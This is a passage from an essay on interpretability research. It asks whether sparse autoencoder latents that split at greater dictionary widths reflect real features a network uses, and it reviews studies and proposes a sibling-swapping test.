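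Jerpelea and Ananthram then stopped blocks with strongly overlapping directions from being active together. On a version of the data in which features tended to occur together, this raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. In real vision models, they found most features still spread across several blocks. They also saw the opposite problem in the artificial data, where one block sometimes covered up to three separate straight-line features.

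Block-sparse dictionaries therefore reduce splitting, but they also require the analyst to choose a block size. One of Dalili and Mahdavi's blocks for GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of the block's space. The block could represent one broad feature or several that happened to fit in it. Fel and colleagues also suspect that their method would not suit language well if applied directly, because language has other kinds of structure.

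### Where to cut

If some features are continuous, endless splitting isn't evidence against a fixed set of features, but the latents it produces aren't members of that set. A latent for temperatures around 20 degrees, for example, would cover only part of a feature, and its boundaries would depend on the dictionary's width, its sparsity and perhaps the random seed.

The best place to cut could also depend on what somebody wants to know. A road crew needs to distinguish temperatures above and below freezing, while a doctor needs to tell a normal body temperature from a fever. Both use the same scale, and neither cut is correct for every purpose. The interest-relative reading could therefore be right about the slices even if the fixed-set reading is right about the quantities.

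The quantities may not always be obvious, either. In Llama, some latents for years were active every ten years, following the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. The network might have one quantity for time, or separate features for the decade and the position within it. This is the same problem as deciding whether "blue square" is one feature or two, and calling the result a manifold doesn't solve it.

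### Separate features can make the same shapes

Peng and colleagues reply that separate features can produce these curves too. They gave the Gemini embedding model all 366 dates in a leap year, written as a month and a day, and picked out 12 latents related to months from their widest dictionary. When they plotted the main patterns of variation in how active these latents were, ignoring their directions, the dates formed a manifold like the one in the original embeddings. They found the same with eight color latents and 374 colors.

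These shapes must come from the way the activations vary together, because the researchers didn't use the directions. If every date activated only its own month's latent, always with the same strength, the 12 months would all be the same distance apart and wouldn't form a ring. A ring can appear if the latents for neighboring months are partly active together.

This shows that a curve isn't enough to refute the idea of separate atomic features. But the result isn't much evidence for them either, because overlapping slices of a circle would produce the same ring. Peng and colleagues also chose the latents by inspection, all from one dictionary.

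A better test would use texts that mention two opposite months, such as January and July. Peng and colleagues postulate that no combination of up to 2K feature directions comes close to canceling out, where K is the largest number of features active at once. If K is at least 6, the directions for 12 separate month features must be independent, so they need 12 dimensions. Months on a flat circle would need only two dimensions, and opposite months would cancel.

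We could therefore take the part of the embedding that varies from month to month and compare its squared length for one month and for two. If the months are separate features at right angles and the model adds them at full strength, the squared length for January and July together should be about 1.8 times that for January alone. If January and July are opposite points on a flat circle, the squared length for the two together should be close to zero. Both months' latents should be fully active in the first case, and at least one should be much weaker in the second.

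Real rings may not be flat, which would make the result less clear-cut. In the InceptionV1 block, a simple circle accounts for 59% of the variation, while patterns that repeat two and three times around the ring account for 18% and 12%. Opposite points cancel in patterns that repeat an odd number of times and reinforce each other in those that repeat an even number. A ring like that would give a ratio between 0.7 and about 1.2. That is still well below 1.8, so the test could distinguish it from 12 separate features.

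Months also have sharp boundaries in the calendar, so a network might represent them separately even if it represents other quantities continuously. For temperature, researchers could train several dictionaries from different seeds and compare where the latents' ranges begin and end. These boundaries should be the same in every dictionary if the latents are separate features, but could move if they are slices of a continuous scale.

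## Testing whether the network itself uses the finer distinctions

Even if every dictionary divided the activations in exactly the same places, the network might not use those divisions. Some regularities in text show up in a network's activations whether or not later layers use them, so dictionaries could agree simply because the text is the same. To find out whether a finer latent matters to the network, researchers have to test whether it affects the network's later computation.

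### A model that draws animals

In a forum comment, Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at Goodfire, imagined a model that draws any animal a person asks for. Its first thirty layers convert the request into fifty numbers describing the animal, such as its size, furriness and tail length. The next thirty layers produce the drawing from those numbers and don't need the concept of a giraffe. If someone set the fifty numbers to describe a unicorn, these layers would draw one, even if the training data contained no unicorns.

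Suppose researchers train a dictionary on the later layers while people ask the network to draw many kinds of animals. Bushnaq guesses that the dictionary would have latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and that a wider one would add "fat giraffe". One active latent per drawing is much sparser than fifty. These latents could have clear descriptions and recur in every training run, but they would reflect which animals people ask for, even though the network would still draw using size, furriness and tail length.

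The example is less worrying for language models, which deal with a huge number of subjects but only a few in any one text. A dictionary of limited width might do better to represent animals with fifty latents that work together than with thousands of latents for particular animals. But the pressure to share latents weakens as the dictionary widens, so widening could move it away from the variables that the network uses.

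*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* later gave a version in which the network uses both kinds of variable. A language model has directions for a thousand animals, all within a fifty-dimensional space whose axes are attributes. Some of its circuits (parts that carry out a particular computation) read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read an attribute such as furriness, for example to predict that an animal will bother people with allergies.

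This model uses 1,050 variables, but no dictionary can have all of them as latents with the right values. The animal latents add up to the whole activation, and so do the attribute latents, so including both would give twice the activation. Halving every value would correct the sum, but then no latent would have the value that a circuit reads. A network could therefore have a definite, finite set of features that no dictionary of any width fully recovers. Peng and colleagues' postulate excludes this case because it requires the activation to be the sum of all the active features.

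Someone in the same discussion objected that an elephant in this model is only a bundle of attributes, so the fifty attributes are the real units. Bushnaq replied that a circuit for facts about a particular animal would then connect to all fifty attributes, which would make it very hard to recognize. I think this is a convincing reason to include the animals in an explanation. But the argument is about making the circuit easier to understand, so someone who favors the interest-relative reading could accept it too.

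### Whether split latents have different effects

SAE training uses only the network's activations, not their effects on its output. Bricken and colleagues pointed out that these effects can therefore serve as a separate check. Their latents for "the" seem to pass it, since the one for "the" in machine learning text promoted next words such as "dataset", while the one for abstract algebra promoted words such as "quotient".

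However, composite latents would pass the same check. The steps from this one-layer model's neurons to its next-token scores are essentially all linear, so if the latent for "the" in abstract algebra is a composite of word and topic, its effect on the scores is the sum of their separate effects. The topic direction alone would promote "quotient". The different effects show that the network distinguishes the topics, but not that it has a separate feature for each combination of word and topic.

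Alternatively, only the broad latent may matter. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. The wide dictionary then has no latent for punctuation in general, even if that is the category that affects the model's behavior.

Shi and colleagues found no study establishing that split latents have distinct causal roles. One difficulty is that the usual experiment, removing a latent and seeing what changes, works badly for siblings (latents that split from the same parent). According to *Many Are My Names* (2026), other latents that carry the same information can make up for the missing one, and the model can also recover the information from other tokens in the text. In a preliminary check, removing a single latent rarely changed even behavior that the researchers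 knew it was tied to, so they preferred steering, which adds a latent's direction to the activation.

Comparing the effects of two removals has another problem. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define the causal similarity of latents j and k as

s(j, k) = E[eⱼ · eₖ] / √(E‖eⱼ‖² × E‖eₖ‖²)

Here eⱼ is the change in the output when latent j is removed from an input, and E is the average over inputs. If two latents are never active together, then on every input at least one of the changes is zero, so their causal similarity is zero. The latents for "the" in machine learning and in abstract algebra would score zero even if removing each one had exactly the same kind of effect. More generally, if the later layers respond linearly, the causal similarity can't exceed a measure of how much the two latents are active together.

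We can't use the angle between two directions as a substitute for measuring their effects on the output. Suvorikova and colleagues show that directions at right angles can have identical effects, because later layers may treat them alike. To compare siblings that are never active together, researchers would have to replace one with the other.

### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

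Researchers can also check how much of a dictionary comes from the text by training one on a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE, then measured how well the descriptions predicted which tokens would activate the latents.

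In the largest model, the trained network and copies with random weights had similar scores. In the smallest, the random copies scored lower. Heap and colleagues also gave the trained network meaningless input, with a new random vector every time a word occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance. So the latents from random networks respond to something in the text. A likely explanation is that any particular word is rare, which makes the input sparse, and random layers largely preserve that sparsity. The researchers also found some evidence in toy models that random layers make their input look sparser than it was.

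But most latents in the random networks were active on one token or a few, at every depth, whereas latents in the later layers of the trained networks were less tied to particular tokens. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that dictionaries for trained networks find something extra, not that they find nothing extra.

A clear description of a new latent is therefore only weak evidence that the network uses the distinction it describes, especially if the latent responds to a single rare word. This concern is weaker for latents that depend on the surrounding text, such as one for "the" in abstract algebra. The scores stayed similar on Pythia 160M for widths from about 12,000 to 98,000, but they don't show whether broad latents split as readily in a random network as in a trained one, which would be useful to test. In Gerasimov and colleagues' random copy of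 GPT-2, hardly any latents recurred across seeds, so splits there might not be reproducible.

Trained and random networks are easier to tell apart when researchers know exactly what to look for. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) on a model trained to predict chess moves, where the board position is known. Karvonen's group tested how well latents identified properties of the board and how well a set of latents rebuilt the whole position.

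| Source of the estimate | Identifying properties | Rebuilding the board |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Dictionary, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Supervised classifiers, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The score for rebuilding the board could be misleading even in the trained network. In the first layer, where classifiers found little information about the board, the dictionary still scored 0.52. But that figure included pieces that hadn't moved from their starting squares, and without those squares the score was 0.01.

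Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network unchanged and restricted the dictionary instead. In some of their SAEs, the directions stayed at their random starting values. In others, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 for descriptions, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 for making targeted changes to the model's behavior, compared with 0.72.

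The last result matters most here, because it means a successful intervention doesn't show that the network itself uses a direction. But the looser restriction still allows a lot of learning, since a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that value. Shi and colleagues add that two of the three layers tested for targeted changes were uninformative, because ordinary and restricted dictionaries both scored about 0.5. They also cite a test with a precise target, in which edits had to reproduce the effect of changing the names in a sentence, and frozen random directions did much worse than learned ones. A test of split latents should therefore include random directions and specify the expected change in the output.

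### Decomposing the weights

The variables a network uses depend on its weights, so researchers have also tried to break down the weights directly. Bushnaq recommends this for the model with 1,050 variables. If researchers first separated the weights into simple circuits, they could see which directions each circuit reads, and would find directions for both the animals and the attributes.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, developed a method that recovered known mechanisms in toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

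W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures the activation along a direction v and writes a proportional amount along a direction u. A second network estimates which pieces are necessary for each token. During training, the method removes the other pieces, wholly or partly, and penalizes any change in the output. It tries both random combinations of removals and combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible.

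This requirement discourages splitting. Suppose a matrix multiplies its input along some direction by 1, whatever the context. A decomposition could replace this with ten pieces, each multiplying by 1 and counted as needed in only one context. With only the needed piece switched on, the output is correct. But the method also switches on pieces counted as unneeded, and with all ten on, the input is multiplied by 10 instead of 1. An SAE can split features without this error because its inactive latents always contribute zero.

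Bushnaq and colleagues then varied the number of available pieces from about 19,000 to 156,000. The number in use (active at least once in a million tokens) stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and accuracy hardly changed. For comparison, they trained transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. When they widened the transcoders from about 4,000 latents to 32,000, the number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion.

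No SAE study covered so far found such a clear plateau in a language model. The penalties in the loss could have produced the plateau, as the L1 penalty can for SAEs, but this is less likely because the researchers report the same pattern in every model they decomposed, over a wide range of settings.

The pieces are much less stable than their number. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with other seeds and matched each direction to the closest one, the average cosine was 0.48 for u, 0.52 for v, and 0.28 for whole pieces. Ordinary transcoders were more consistent, at 0.81 for the design that treats each layer separately. Bushnaq and colleagues think it quite possible that a network has a range of equally good decompositions. If so, the plateau would be evidence that the number of mechanisms is finite, but not that there is only one correct list of them.

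They also checked for splitting by counting how many pieces in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest. Only 2.7% did, compared with 57% of the latents in a narrow transcoder. I put less weight on this than on the plateau, because pieces from different decompositions rarely resemble each other, so few could have two matches.

The decomposition also misses some of what the model does. With only the needed pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12% of its training. The equivalent figure for GPT-4 was 10% when one of its layers was replaced with the reconstruction from Gao and colleagues' widest dictionary. A long enough search also found combinations of pieces that had been judged unneeded but whose removal ruined the output. The 7,000 pieces therefore may not include every distinction that the model uses.

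### Swapping siblings

Researchers could test split latents more directly by replacing one sibling with another. Nobody seems to have run the test proposed below.

1. Choose a parent latent from a narrow dictionary and two of its children from a wider one. Check on new texts that the children are active on different parts of the parent's inputs.
2. Find texts on which the first child is active. At each token where it has some strength z, subtract z times its direction from the activation and add z times the second child's direction.
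3. Measure the change in the model's next-token probabilities, including the words that the second child should promote.
4. Push the original activations by the same distance in random directions and measure the change again.
5. Repeat with children from wider dictionaries, at several sparsity settings and with several seeds.

The second step cancels whatever the siblings' directions have in common. For example, if z is 5 and the cosine between the two directions is 0.8, the swap moves the activation by 5 × √(2 − 2 × 0.8), or about 3.2, and the random push should be the same length. In the idealized split described by Suvorikova and colleagues, all the children have the same direction and differ only in when they are active, so swapping them would not change the signal that later layers receive.

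The random directions should vary the way real activations do. Otherwise, many would point where activations hardly ever vary, and changes along them might not affect the network. The strengths should also be normal for both siblings. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a test that went wrong because it pushed a toy model the wrong way along a direction the model did use. The measured effect was exactly zero because the model's output can't go below zero.

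Each swap would also need to be tested on many different texts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that the effect of steering varies between inputs and sometimes goes against the intended direction. It also notes that a latent can have a coherent role without always promoting the same words.

The model that draws animals would pass this test even though it has no feature for fat giraffes. Swapping "giraffe" for "fat giraffe" would make the drawing fatter, probably changing it much more than a random push would. The test therefore needs another step, which is to add the difference between the two directions on inputs where a different parent is active, such as "elephant". If the elephant gets fatter by about the same amount, the model is using fatness, and "fat giraffe" is a composite.

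The same step would help with "the" in abstract algebra. Researchers could subtract the direction of the machine learning latent for "the" from that of the algebra latent, then add the result where a latent for "of" in machine learning is active. If the network represents word and topic separately, this should change the topic there too. If it has a dedicated feature for each combination, the effect should be weaker or different. The addition has to be made in a layer with nonlinear layers after it, because when only linear steps remain, adding a given direction has the same effect on the scores everywhere.

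| Reading | Swapping siblings | Adding the difference under another parent | At greater widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set among the finest latents | Changes the output more than a random push | Has little of the same effect | Swaps keep working until every feature has a latent, after which new siblings are interchangeable |
| Fixed set among coarser latents | Changes the output if the siblings contain different features | Has the same effect | New siblings differ only by features already found |
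| Fixed set at several levels of generality | Changes specific predictions and leaves general ones alone | Has the same effect only while the siblings are composites | Broad latents return, and swapping their children doesn't affect them |
| Fixed set of continuous quantities | Moves the output a short way along a scale | Depends on whether the parents share the quantity | The effect shrinks steadily as the slices get thinner |
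| Several real grains | Has predictable effects for broad and narrow latents alike | Could go either way | Narrower siblings explain smaller changes, with no natural end |
| Interest-relative | Matters for some outputs and not for others | Depends on the output | The width with the most useful siblings depends on the output |

If a continuous quantity lies on a circle of radius 1 and the dictionary cuts it into n slices, neighboring latents are 2 sin(π/n) apart, which is 0.77 for eight slices and 0.26 for 24. For small changes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, grows with the square of the distance. The effect of swapping one latent for its neighbor should therefore fall by almost 90% between eight and 24 slices. The effect of a random push of the same length would shrink too, so researchers need to report the size of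 the swap's effect as well as its ratio to the random one. Separate features wouldn't show this decline, because their directions don't move closer together as the dictionary widens.

The interest-relative reading is harder to test in this way. Swapping the base64 latents for letters with those for digits should change whether the model predicts a letter or a digit next, but have little effect on whether it predicts base64 or English. A defender of the fixed-set reading would explain this by saying that the network has a feature for each distinction. The result would count against the interest-relative reading only if the same divisions appeared whichever outputs researchers measured. They could start with the existing dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2.
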